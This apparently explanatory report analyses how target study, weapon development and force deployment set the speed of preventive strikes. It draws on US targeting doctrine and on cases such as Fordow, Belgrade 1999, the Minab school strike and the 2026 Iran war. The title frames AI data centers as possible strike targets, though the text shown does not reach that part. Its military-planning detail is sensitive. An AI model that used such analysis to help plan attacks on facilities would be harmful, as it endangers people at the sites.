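# How advance planning and rehearsal set the speed of preventive strikes, and what equivalent preparation against AI data centers would involve

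## What happens between a warning and a strike

The time between a leader's final order and a military strike can range from hours to months, even for the same country. The usual explanation is that armed forces have little left to do once the order comes if they have already studied the target, built a weapon for it and moved aircraft within reach. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 made the role of preparation a current issue. Some policy analysts now also ask whether states could prepare in a similar way to strike the data centers where a rival trains its AI systems.

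A state launches a preventive strike to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability later, and a pre-emptive strike when it believes that an attack on it is imminent. The encyclopedia entry *Preemptive Strike* gives Israel's attack on Egyptian forces on June 5, 1967, as its example of pre-emption. Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq is a common example of prevention, because Israeli leaders feared bombs that Iraq might build in later years.

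Governments often blur pre-emption and prevention. In 2002 and 2003, Bush administration officials spoke of acting pre-emptively against Iraq, but they described a gathering threat, which makes the invasion preventive. They had some reason to prefer the word "pre-emptive", since pre-emption carries less stigma and most scholars today equate preventive war with aggression.

The distinction also affects timing. A government that expects an attack tomorrow has to fight with whatever it has today, but one that worries about a weapons plant three years from completion can prepare for two years and then choose the day. A preventive strike that looks sudden may therefore follow years of preparation. Preventive attackers can still face deadlines, for instance when a rival is about to move its equipment underground.

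### The four parts of the timeline

The time between the appearance of a danger and the first explosion has four parts.

- Detection runs from the moment the danger arises until intelligence services recognize it and tell the country's leaders.
- Decision runs from that report to the leaders' final order. They may ask for confirmation, consult allies, try diplomacy or simply wait.
- Remaining preparation is the work still undone when leaders decide, which the armed forces must finish before the strike can start.
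- Execution runs from the launch of the strike to the first weapon's impact. A ballistic missile may need minutes, and bombers that fly from another continent may need most of a day.

Added together, they give a simple formula:

**total time = detection + decision + remaining preparation + execution**

Order-to-strike time, the time from the leader's final order to the first weapon's impact, covers only the last two terms, so it tends to make a strike look fast. A country could take two years to notice a weapons plant, argue about it for another year and then bomb it 12 hours after the order, and its order-to-strike time would be 12 hours.

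In the formula, preparation adds delay only if it is unfinished when leaders decide to strike. The armed forces can complete some of it before the danger appears and some while leaders are still deciding. In the US, a prepare-to-deploy order puts units on shorter notice to move, and a deployment order sends them. Leaders can issue both well before the execute order that starts the operation, so units can prepare while the decision is being made.

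### Why the longest unfinished task sets the delay

Different teams can often work at the same time. Analysts can study a target while engineers build a weapon and crews train. In that case the tasks do not add up, and the remaining preparation is as long as the longest task still open:

**remaining preparation = max(r₁, r₂, … rₙ)**

Here each r is the time still needed to finish one task, and a finished task has an r of zero.

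In a hypothetical case, studying the target takes 24 months, developing a weapon for it takes 36 months, moving forces into range takes 6 weeks, and rehearsing takes 2 weeks. The delay after the order depends on which of these tasks are already complete.

| Finished before the order | Longest unfinished task | Remaining preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Weapon | 36 months |
| Everything except the weapon | Weapon | 36 months |
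| The weapon only | Target study | 24 months |
| Everything except moving forces | Moving forces | 6 weeks |
| Everything | None | None |

An attacker who has finished three of the four tasks but lacks the weapon waits as long as one who has done nothing. Finishing only the weapon saves a year. Early rehearsal saves time only when the other three tasks are also complete, and then it saves two weeks. The time saved by preparing any one task therefore depends on how far along the others are.

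Preparation cannot reduce the total below the sum of the other three terms. If detection takes 20 days, decision takes 5 and execution takes 1, the fully prepared attacker would strike 26 days after the danger arises, and 25 of those days would pass before the order. The attacker who still has to move forces would need 68 days, and the one who starts from nothing would need three years and 26 days. The fully prepared attacker could save more time only through quicker intelligence, a quicker decision or a shorter flight.

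It is optimistic to assume that all four tasks can run at the same time. Engineers cannot design a weapon to reach a bunker without an estimate of the bunker's depth, and crews cannot fully rehearse with a weapon that does not exist. If the engineers need the first 12 months of the target study, and the crews need the finished weapon, the tasks must run in sequence for 12 months, 36 months and 2 weeks. An attacker starting from nothing would then wait four years and two weeks, and would move forces into place during that time. If every task had to wait for the one before it, the delay would be five years and eight weeks. Project managers call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path, and it is the more accurate measure of the delay wherever one task needs the results of another.

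### A plan and a force that can carry it out

A military staff writes a contingency plan in peacetime for an event that may never happen. A ready force is the people and equipment able to carry out such a plan now. Armed forces can have one without the other. Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), for a course for future US commanders and staff officers, lists planning and preparing as separate activities of command, followed by executing and assessing.

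US planners distinguish between *apportioned* forces, which a commander may assume will be available when writing a plan, and *allocated* forces, the actual units the Pentagon provides for an operation. The two may be different units, so a plan can be complete while the bombers it counts on are serving another command or under repair. In the formula, finishing a plan therefore removes only planning from the list of open tasks.

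### Planning in peacetime and in a crisis

The main US manual on military planning is Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*. Its current edition dates from July 1, 2025, and the Air Command and Staff College teaches four planning functions from it: analyzing strategic guidance, developing a concept, developing the plan and evaluating the plan. According to a March 2025 doctrine chart (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025), only people with a Defense Department access card could read current joint publications online. The account of plan levels below therefore follows the December 2020 edition, which the Joint Staff published openly. The college still teaches students to distinguish plans by their level of detail, so the general scheme has survived, though the contents of each level may have changed.

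In peacetime, the staff of a combatant command (the headquarters in charge of US forces for a region or a function) plans for a hypothetical event. It has to assume how much warning there will be, which allies will open their airfields and which forces will be available. It has months to test those assumptions and send the plan up for review before storing it for possible use.

In a crisis, the staff has days or weeks to respond to a real event with an order that real units can act on. It goes through much the same steps as in peacetime. The Air Force version that the college teaches has seven: start planning, analyze the mission, develop courses of action, test them in wargames, compare them, obtain approval for one, and write the order. Under pressure, staffs shorten these steps, work on several at once, and look for an existing plan to adapt. Most of the thinking is already done if the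 plan's assumptions fit the event, but the staff may have to redo large parts of the plan if they don't, for example because the host country has closed a base it relied on.

How much an existing plan helps also depends on how far its authors took it. The 2020 edition has four levels.

| Level | Product | What it contains | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commander's estimate | Several possible courses of action and a recommended one, sometimes with a list of forces | A worked-out plan for any of them |
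| 2 | Base plan | The concept of the operation, the major forces, the approach to supply and support, and an expected timeline | Annexes and a deployment schedule |
| 3 | Concept plan (CONPLAN) | A shortened operation plan with selected annexes, such as those on intelligence and logistics | Full detail and, in many cases, a deployment schedule |
| 4 | Operation plan (OPLAN) | The full concept, every annex that applies and a deployment schedule | Actual units and dates, which come with the order |

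The deployment schedule is officially called "time-phased force and deployment data". It lists which units and cargo will move, where they start, how they travel, and when each must arrive. A large operation depends on this schedule because ports and airfields can handle only so many ships and aircraft a day, and aircraft that arrive a week before their fuel trucks have to wait for them.

These levels measure how detailed a plan is, which is a poor guide to how soon a strike could begin. An operation plan for a major war may take months to carry out because the deployment schedule itself runs for months. A raid by a few aircraft on a single site needs a much shorter plan, and its crews may be ready to go because they have practiced it many times. The manual is also advisory, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* carries a notice that the commander's judgment comes first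 in all situations. Joint Publication 5-0 is therefore good evidence of what an American staff should produce, but weak evidence of what any staff had finished before a particular strike. It is weaker still for other countries, which have their own systems.

### How preparation decays

Militaries have to keep renewing their preparations for a strike. If a rival pours concrete over a tunnel entrance or installs new air defenses, part of the target study goes out of date. Crews who have rehearsed the mission move to other jobs. When an aircraft carrier sails home at the end of its deployment, the navy must send another before it can strike from the same waters.

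By the same arithmetic, a fully prepared attacker in the invented case would face a two-week delay if its trained crews left and a six-week delay if its forces went home. If both happened, the delay would still be six weeks, provided the new crews could rehearse while the rest of the force was on its way. If they had to wait until everything had arrived, the delay would be eight weeks.

Changes at the target can cause much longer delays. If the rival digs deeper than the weapon can reach, the attacker has to resume weapon development. The strike could then be 36 months away again, even with forces in place and crews fully trained. A smaller change, such as a new fence or a relocated guard post, might take analysts an afternoon to account for.

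Plans also go out of date, and US doctrine addresses this in its fourth planning function, plan evaluation. The 2020 edition, which called this function "plan assessment", lets a commander who reviews an existing plan refine, adapt, terminate or execute it. Such reviews take planners and intelligence analysts away from other work. Keeping ships and aircraft near a target for years costs much more and makes them unavailable in every other region.

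Few governments can therefore keep every preparation complete indefinitely, and the time each one takes suggests which can wait. Target study and weapon development take years, so an attacker who puts them off until the danger is obvious will probably be too late. Rehearsing and moving forces take weeks, and the readiness they provide lapses quickly, so they are better left until a decision seems close. An attacker who waits, however, may get less than six weeks' notice of the danger.

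## Finding and studying the target in advance

Studying a target can take years, but a military can begin with little commitment because the work needs intelligence and analysts, not aircraft, a foreign base or a new weapon. US forces call this work target development, which means finding, studying and documenting a target until a commander could approve an attack. Analysts keep the results in a target folder, which may sit unused for years.

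The Joint Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the main American manual on targeting, describes a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives, analysts develop and rank targets, planners compare weapons, the commander assigns forces, units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results. Staffs can work on several phases at once and return to earlier ones. Much of this work happens in peacetime. The regional commands keep databases of targets for their contingency plans, and they can normally give a newly appointed commander a list of targets and perhaps the target folders too.

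### From a location to an approved target

Analysts first locate the site and describe its size, shape and hardening (protection such as burial or concrete over the openings). Errors in the coordinates are dangerous because a satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates it is given, whatever is there.

Analysts then work out what the site does. The Joint Staff warns that this is often difficult and that analysts have to infer much of it from the facts they have. They also ask whether another site could take over the work and how quickly the owner could rebuild. In a preventive strike, the answers largely determine whether the attack would delay the owner by years or weeks.

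Analysts then break the system down into its parts to find the ones that matter most. In the manual's example, an air defense system includes airfields, radars and missile sites, and an airfield depends on runways, fuel, munitions, maintenance areas and personnel. Damage to one part may stop the whole site, while the owner may be able to repair another overnight.

Planners can now choose a weapon and a fuze, the device that sets off the explosive, to do the damage they want to the target. Americans call this task weaponeering.

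The planners also estimate the harm to civilians. The Joint Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), an instruction on this task, builds the method on five questions:

- Can the attacker positively identify the object it wants to hit?
- Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
- Would a different weapon or method reduce the harm and still do the job?
- If not, how many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
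- Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and should a more senior commander decide?

If the answer to the first question is wrong, the other four answers are about the wrong building.

A separate check compares the target with the no-strike list, which records protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. The same instruction has a procedure for changing a place's status on the list, because a hospital can close or a barracks can become a school.

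Approval comes last, after two reviews. In the first, called vetting, intelligence agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency examine the evidence. Before vetting, a target's folder needs some information on possible civilian harm and a statement of intelligence gain or loss, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. That statement covers the intelligence the attacker would lose by destroying the site, such as communications it had been intercepting. In the second review, called validation, the command checks that attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war.

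The commander can then approve the target unless it counts as "sensitive", in which case the president or the secretary of defense decides. A target is sensitive if attacking it would probably cause heavy civilian harm, serious diplomatic trouble or a chemical or radiological hazard. Most nuclear sites targeted in preventive strikes would qualify.

Under the Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), only the office responsible for a record in the controlled part of the main target database can create, update or delete it. Other users can submit corrections for that office to review. This protects finished intelligence from careless edits, but a correct report about a building may change nothing until that office acts on it.

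### The study of Fordow

Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain about 60 miles south of Tehran, is the best-known case of a target studied long before it was attacked. American B-2 bombers struck it early on June 22, 2025, local time. Four days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the preparation at a press briefing. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025) reproduces his description.

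The agency is the Pentagon's center of expertise on deeply buried targets. In 2009, Caine said, one of its officers was shown photographs and highly classified intelligence about Fordow, then a large construction project in the Iranian mountains, and was assigned to study it with the intelligence agencies. A colleague soon joined, and the two worked on the site for more than 15 years.

They studied the geology and the weather, and they watched the Iranians dig. They examined the excavated material, the construction materials and their sources, and the equipment going in and out. They also studied the ventilation and exhaust shafts, the electrical systems and the environmental controls.

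The officers realized that the United States had no weapon able to destroy the plant, and they helped to develop the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bunker-penetrating bomb. Planners also used the officers' study to find a way in through two ventilation shafts, and assigned six bombs to each. The first was to clear the opening, the next four were to go down the shaft and explode inside, and the sixth was a spare in case an earlier bomb or aircraft failed. Each bomb had its own heading, impact angle and fuze setting.

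In the days before the attack, Iran covered the shafts with concrete. Caine said the planners knew the dimensions of the covers and allowed for them by using the first bomb at each shaft to break through. The covers made the description of the entrance outdated after more than 15 years of study, and the planners could adjust only because someone was still monitoring the site.

All of this comes from officials who were celebrating the operation. The US Department of Defense's *'Historically Successful' Strike on Iranian Nuclear Site* (2025) praises the operation in its title and states that the bombs destroyed the facilities. Caine was more cautious and left the damage assessment to the intelligence agencies. By the time of the briefing, the Defense Intelligence Agency had already assessed that the strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted President Trump's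 public claims, according to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report. The agency's director later lost his job.

The briefing is good evidence that a long study took place and that the planners used it. It is much weaker evidence that the study was as complete as Caine suggested, since nobody outside the government can check whether two officers followed every piece of equipment. It also doesn't show that studying such a site takes 15 years. Iran was still building for part of that time, the bomb was in development, and no president gave the order until 2025. The two officers may well have had a usable folder many years earlier.

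### Targets that move

Fordow stayed in one place throughout the study. The Joint Staff distinguishes fixed targets from mobile ones, and asks analysts to estimate how long a mobile target will stay where it is. Planners can schedule an attack on a fixed site to the minute, but they often prepare an attack on a mobile target without setting a time, and carry it out when someone finds the target. One example in the Joint Staff's manual is a wanted enemy leader whose location has just become known.

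The strike that killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on February 28, 2026, was of this kind. Intelligence services had tracked him beforehand, but the strike depended on current intelligence about one meeting. Long study of a leader's homes, offices, guards and habits can narrow the search, but it cannot establish where the leader will be on a given morning.

A fixed site has to be located only once and then confirmed, whereas a person has to be located again after every move. If intelligence officers learn of a meeting 12 hours before it begins, the leaders' decision, any remaining preparation and the flight of the weapons all have to fit into those 12 hours. Advance preparation is therefore especially valuable against a moving target, even though it cannot establish where the target will be.

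Fresh information can also be wrong. On August 29, 2021, an American missile killed 10 civilians in Kabul (Associated Press, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). The US military had followed the victims' car for hours and mistaken the driver for a bomber. The Joint Staff applies the same general standards of evidence to hurried attacks as to planned ones, but concedes that analysts may be unable to describe the targets of hurried attacks in as much detail.

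### Belgrade, 1999

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three Chinese journalists and wounded about 20 people.

CIA director George Tenet explained the error to the House intelligence committee that July. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred yards away. CIA officers had its street address but no coordinates, so they estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets. Soldiers use similar methods to navigate on land, but these methods are far too imprecise for bombing. The embassy had moved in 1996, but neither the officers' maps nor the databases that should have exposed the mistake showed its new location. One intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to raise the matter but failed to stop the attack.

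The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded six others in 2000. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

The CIA had proposed this target during the war, so the folder was new, but the records that should have protected the embassy contained old information. Having several reviewers check those records added little safety because the records all had the same gap.

### Minab, 2026

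On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Associated Press reports that teachers had heard bombs were falling on Tehran and were already calling parents to collect their children.

Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead. They were 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. Airwars puts the full toll at 157 to 168 killed and 95 to 111 injured. Reports of the Iranian state media's toll differ. The Associated Press gives it as 168 in all, and Cohen as 168 children and 14 adults. The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on individual names.

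The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next to it. Satellite images show that a fence separated the two by 2016, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The target data was therefore out of date by about ten years or more.

Officials told the New York Times (2026) in March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the building was on a US target list and that, according to its own sources, the inquiry pointed to an American strike.

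Later reports describe several chances to catch the error.

- *The analyst's discovery.* An analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the attack, a US official told the Associated Press, but the people developing targets did not know. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the note was in a software tool with no link to the target database.
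- *The no-strike list.* Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut a Pentagon office for civilian protection, which ended its work on updating the list. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press this, and also that the list was known to be out of date while he worked there. The cuts may have made the problem worse, but they did not create it.
- *The warnings.* The military's databases warned that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war, according to sources cited by Cohen.

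The most serious of these claims is that warnings were bypassed, because it would mean that commanders knew the files were old. That claim rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon told CNN only that the investigation was continuing.

How the building got onto the list is still uncertain. The essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* suggests that analysts recorded the whole compound before 2013, when all of it was military, and that planners then put it into a contingency plan for war with Iran. This is a guess, but it fits the reported facts.

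The role of AI is also in dispute. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that former officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blame the people who build target lists before a war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan summary of a Bloomberg investigation, lists overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. Both explanations could be partly right. Software that picks targets from a database will pass on the database's errors, and the faster it works, the less time people have to notice them.

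The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. Central Command received them in April, but Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that they would not be released until after the midterm elections. President Trump at first said "I don't think it was us" and later said an error based on old intelligence was possible. The physical evidence supports American responsibility. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighboring base that day, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. The outdated-data explanation relies more on unnamed officials, but several news organizations have reported it from their own sources, and it is by far the best supported.

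### Which steps can be finished early

Every step of target development has a part that lasts for years and a part that somebody has to repeat shortly before the attack.

| Step | Years ahead | Shortly before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the target | Coordinates of a fixed site | Confirm them, or find a moving target again |
| Work out its function | Most of the analysis | Check that no building has changed its use |
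| Find the parts that matter | Layout, structure and key equipment | Look for new construction, covers or moved equipment |
| Match weapons | Type of weapon and basic plan of attack | Adjust numbers and settings to any changes |
| Estimate civilian harm | Map of the surroundings | Estimate who will be there on that day and at that hour |
| Check the no-strike list | A first check | Check again, against an updated list |
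| Approve | Legal review and conditions for an attack | Final decision on current facts |

The early part saves the most time, since nobody can reconstruct years of excavation in a week. The late checks are much shorter, but the law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence at Minab shows a failure to take them. In briefing slides, the US Joint Staff also tells planners to review the earlier steps and validate any changes to the target list when they turn a plan into an operation.

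The time these checks take depends mainly on the number of targets. Two specialists who have followed one site for years may need only hours to confirm that it is unchanged. A war plan can contain a thousand targets, most of which nobody has looked at recently. If each target took an analyst four hours, 100 analysts would need a 40-hour week to check them all.

Staffs can start this work while leaders are still deciding, but the first results will be getting old by the time the staffs finish the last. If the order comes before the work is done, the commander can delay the strike, drop the unchecked targets or attack using old information. According to Cohen's sources, commanders attacked using old information in February 2026.

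## Putting forces in place before the order

Even an up-to-date target folder is no use if the aircraft are too far away to strike. In early 2026, the US government considered striking Iran twice within seven weeks. On January 14, with few forces nearby, President Trump held back. On February 27, after a build-up of several weeks, he gave the order, and aircraft took off less than ten hours later. Pre-positioned forces, those placed within reach of the target before the order, contributed to the different outcome, but other things had also changed since January.

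### What has to be within reach

An attacker first needs strike aircraft and missiles. Fighters fly from land bases or aircraft carriers, and warships can fire cruise missiles from hundreds of miles away. Few fighters can reach a distant target and return on their own fuel, so the attacker also needs tankers to refuel them in flight.

Rescue forces, which usually include helicopters, escort aircraft and medics, also have to be close, because enemy soldiers may reach a downed crew within hours. An air force can lose aircraft even without enemy fire. The United States lost three F-15E fighters that way in one night in the first days of the 2026 war, though their crews survived.

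Finally, the attacker needs defenses if the rival can retaliate. Against ballistic missiles, US forces rely mainly on two ground-based systems, Patriot and THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense). Each battery protects only a limited area and has a limited number of interceptor missiles.

At a briefing on March 2, General Caine said the 2026 build-up included hundreds of fighters, dozens of tankers, two carrier strike groups, thousands of personnel and a steady flow of munitions and fuel (*Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, transcript from the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name). Commanders also quietly moved civilians and non-essential staff away from bases in the region, which left fewer people for the air defenses to protect.

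### January 14: the strike that did not happen

Protests broke out across Iran in late December 2025, and the government killed thousands of people while suppressing them. Trump publicly promised to help the protesters. By January 14 his security advisers expected him to approve airstrikes that day, according to a Washington Post reconstruction by Strobel, Hudson and colleagues, *In Iran crisis, Trump confronted limits of US military power*. Washington had alerted allies and advised staff to leave al-Udeid, a large air base in Qatar. At about 3:30 p.m., Pentagon aides preparing for a long night learned they could go home.

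The forces in the region were thin. *All the President's men*, a New York Times reconstruction by Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, reports that no aircraft carrier was there and that fighter squadrons were still in Europe and the United States. The bases that housed roughly 40,000 American troops were short of air defenses. One carrier group had gone to the Caribbean for the operation against Venezuela, and two days later another carrier, the *Abraham Lincoln*, was still in the South China Sea, more than a week's sailing away.

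Israel was not ready either, because it had fired vast numbers of interceptors during its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025 and needed time to rebuild its supply and deploy more batteries. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called Trump on January 14 and asked for a delay until later in the month.

Trump also had reasons to wait besides the position of ships. Iran sent word that it had canceled the planned executions of 800 people. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt urged restraint, partly because they feared Iranian retaliation against the region. A person close to the administration told the Post that the available strikes would clearly not have brought down the Iranian government.

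### Six weeks of preparation

Trump responded by ordering a build-up and secret joint planning with Israel, according to Axios' *Two months, two tracks*. The *Lincoln* sailed west, and the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* crossed the Atlantic from the Caribbean. Members of the Vermont Air National Guard who had been mobilized for the Venezuela operation took their F-35s across the Atlantic instead of going home.

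How long the United States needed depended on what it wanted to do.

| Operation | When forces were ready, or officials expected them to be | Time after January 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A quick, limited strike | January 14, according to one US official | None |
| A strike with better protection for Israel and US bases | Late January or early February | Two to three weeks |
| A campaign lasting several weeks | Mid-February | About a month |

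By the third week of February, ships and aircraft were no longer the main reason to wait. American and Israeli planners were preparing to attack on Saturday, February 21, four days after a round of nuclear talks ended with little progress. The attack was delayed by a week, and Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* reports several explanations from officials. Some cited bad weather. One Trump administration official called that explanation "bull", then conceded there had been a weather problem. An Israeli official said the Americans needed better coordination with the Israeli military.

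If the Israeli official was right, the two countries had enough forces in place on February 21 but had not finished planning how to use them together, which was the longest task left.

The delay also left time for another round of talks in Geneva on February 26. Officials disagree about whether these talks were sincere or meant to keep Iran's leaders off guard. Mazzetti and colleagues report that the two governments discussed striking that Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday night. They settled on Saturday morning because of intelligence about where Khamenei would be.

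### Nine hours and 37 minutes

Central Command received Trump's final order at 3:38 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, February 27. More than 100 aircraft launched 9 hours and 37 minutes later, at 1:15 a.m. on Saturday (9:45 a.m. in Tehran). Caine gave the time of launch, not of the first impact, so this interval differs slightly from the order-to-strike time.

In those hours, air defense crews checked their systems, pilots went through their missions one last time, ground crews loaded the final weapons, and the two carrier groups moved toward their launch points. Cyber and space units then began disrupting Iran's communications and sensors before the aircraft took off.

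The gap of 9 hours and 37 minutes is an upper limit on how long the remaining preparation took. It may have taken much less, because the two governments had timed the attack to a meeting of Iranian leaders. If the meeting had been three hours earlier, the crews might have been ready by then.

The gap also made up less than 1 percent of the six weeks between January 14 and the launch, during which the United States moved its forces and Trump tried diplomacy.

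### Was the missing piece attack or defense?

Trump appears to have had the means to attack Iran in January, when he held back, although US forces were thinner then than when he struck. A US official told Axios that on January 14 the military "was in a position to do something really fast", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump shelved Iran attack after ally warnings, diplomatic breakthrough*.

The more specific worries were about Iranian retaliation. Pentagon officials told the Post they had less firepower in the region than they wanted for repelling a counterattack. Netanyahu's request concerned Israel's defenses. TWZ's *Trump Claims Iran Has Stopped Killing Protestors* reports that officials told NBC News the United States might lack what it needed to guard against an aggressive Iranian response.

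Iran had given them reason to worry. After the American strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, it signaled its intentions and then fired about a dozen missiles at al-Udeid. In January it warned Gulf states that its next response would be less restrained.

Other officials thought the shortage affected the attack too. Some told Axios that the region was unready for either a strike or a wider war, and that the United States had "sort of missed the window". A White House official rejected this, according to The Yeshiva World's *Israeli and Arab Pressure Helped Dissuade Trump From Striking Iran*.

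These accounts are easier to reconcile if the officials had different operations in mind. A few ships and long-range bombers could have hit some targets in January, but they could not have kept up the weeks of attacks on Iran's missiles, navy and leadership that the United States and Israel began on February 28. NBC reported that Trump wanted a "swift and decisive blow", and the force available on January 14 could not have delivered a decisive one.

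The aims had grown in the meantime. At a meeting on February 18, Caine presented options ranging from a limited strike to a campaign to topple the government, and Vice President JD Vance argued that any attack should be large and fast. Part of the build-up was therefore preparation for a bigger war than the one Trump had considered in January. This weakens the comparison, since the second operation differed from the first in its aims as well as its support.

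By July 24, 2026, the United States had bombed Iran for 13 nights in a row, and Central Command had plans for another 10 to 14 days of much heavier attacks. Trump called off the new campaign even though the United States clearly had the means to carry it out. According to Alhurra's *Seventy-Eight Hours to Stand Down*, Vance and Caine had warned that the current pace could use up interceptors needed for a future conflict with China or Russia. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, argued that a larger attack on Iran's launchers would save interceptors in the long run by reducing the number of incoming missiles.

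The July decision supports the view that defense can be the tighter limit even when the attacking force is ready, but does not prove it. Trump himself cited a possible deal with Iran, and officials disagreed about the reason for the decision. He had also announced in May that he was holding off a planned strike because of "serious negotiations" (Price, 2026, *Trump says he's called off Iran strike planned for Tuesday*). US officials later said that he had never decided on that strike (Axios, 2026, *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack*).

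In January, then, the United States probably had the means to launch a limited strike but not to absorb the response comfortably. It lacked the means to sustain a long campaign or absorb the response to one. Outsiders can't tell how much either shortage mattered to Trump compared with Iran's message and the Gulf states' appeals, since he heard all of them within about a day.

### Israel's weapons inside Iran

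An attacker can also protect itself from retaliation by destroying the rival's missiles on the ground. Israel tried this in June 2025 with weapons and agents it had placed inside Iran.

ProPublica interviewed 10 current and former Israeli intelligence officials about the operation. Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had planned it for more than a year. Truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying brought weapon parts into Iran. Agents there hid equipment in safe houses, in some cases for years, and updated it as technology changed. The attackers, who were Iranians and citizens of other countries, trained for about five months. Some already lived in Iran, and others slipped in just before the attack.

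Mossad organized two groups, each with 14 teams of four to six people. Early on June 13, about 70 commandos fired drones and missiles at air defense batteries and ballistic missile launchers. Others carried out a second wave of attacks the next day. Mossad had also set up a base near Tehran and used drones from it against missile launchers, according to Ynet's *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals*.

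Israeli aircraft struck minutes after the drone attacks, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Ungentlemanly Robots*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Rising Lion’s Air Offensive* puts the first airstrikes at about 3:00 a.m. Israeli time. By 6:25 the aircraft had flown five waves. About 200 fighters used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets.

The agents' weapons were already near their targets, whereas a fighter needs well over an hour to fly the 1,500 kilometers from Israel to Tehran. They also gave Iran almost no warning, because radar does not detect a drone approaching the border hidden in a truck. CSIS argues that hidden weapons of this kind can cut a defender's warning from hours or days to minutes.

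Accounts differ on how much the teams achieved. A senior Israeli intelligence official told ProPublica that they destroyed every air defense battery assigned to them. Iranian media reported that the attackers missed and fled, leaving their equipment behind. Israel lost no crewed aircraft, which fits the Israeli version better. RUSI's *Operation Rising Lion*, by two analysts at a British defense institute, adds that Israeli aircraft used short-range guided bombs on the first night. Crews must fly fairly close to a target to drop these bombs, so Israel must have gained control of the air early.

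The agents were only partly responsible for that control. Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defenses in 2024, and its F-35s probably attacked others on the first night.

The effect on Iran's retaliation is similarly uncertain. Iran first responded with more than 100 drones, about six hours after the initial strikes, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). Ballistic missiles followed. Israeli analysts believe that a commando attack on one launcher made Iranian commanders fear for the rest and delay their missiles. But Israel also killed the head of Iran's missile force and several of his subordinates that morning, which could explain the delay at least as well.

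Even with hidden weapons, Israel needed ordinary defenses. Iran fired nearly 300 ballistic missiles in the first three days, and around a dozen got through. A US destroyer and a THAAD battery in Israel helped stop the others.

### Range as a substitute for nearby bases

The United States can avoid moving some forces by flying from home. Its B-2 bombers are based in Missouri and can reach Iran by refueling in the air. They flew there in June 2025 to bomb Fordow and Natanz, another enrichment site, and again in the 2026 war. Each round trip took 37 hours.

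Long flights have political advantages. The bombers need no runway in the Middle East, so no host government can block their takeoff, and Iran cannot hit them on the ground. They can also take off before leaders make a final decision. In June 2025 Trump announced that he would decide "within the next two weeks", and B-2s were over Iran about 48 hours later. According to Axios' *It was a headfake* (2025), he had remained open to calling off the mission if diplomacy offered an alternative.

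Flying from the United States lengthens the execution time. If the outward flight takes half of the 37-hour round trip, a B-2 that leaves Missouri after the final order arrives more than 18 hours later. That is almost twice the gap between Trump's order and the launch on February 28. Any B-2 that struck in the opening minutes that day would have had to take off before the order. Caine included "bombers from the States" in the first wave of launches, which suggests they reached Iran many hours after the war began.

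Range also limits the size of an attack. The United States has only about 20 B-2s, and a bomber that spends 37 hours on one mission cannot fly another the same day, as a fighter based nearby can. US forces needed carriers, regional bases and ships with cruise missiles to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war. Long flights also depend on tankers, which need airfields along the route.

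Israel has had to rely on long-range flights because it has no carriers and no bases next to Iran. RUSI describes how Israel kept its fighters in the air longer with refueling tankers and with extra fuel tanks fitted closely to the aircraft. The fall of the Assad government in Syria and the weakening of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed force in Lebanon, then made the route safer.
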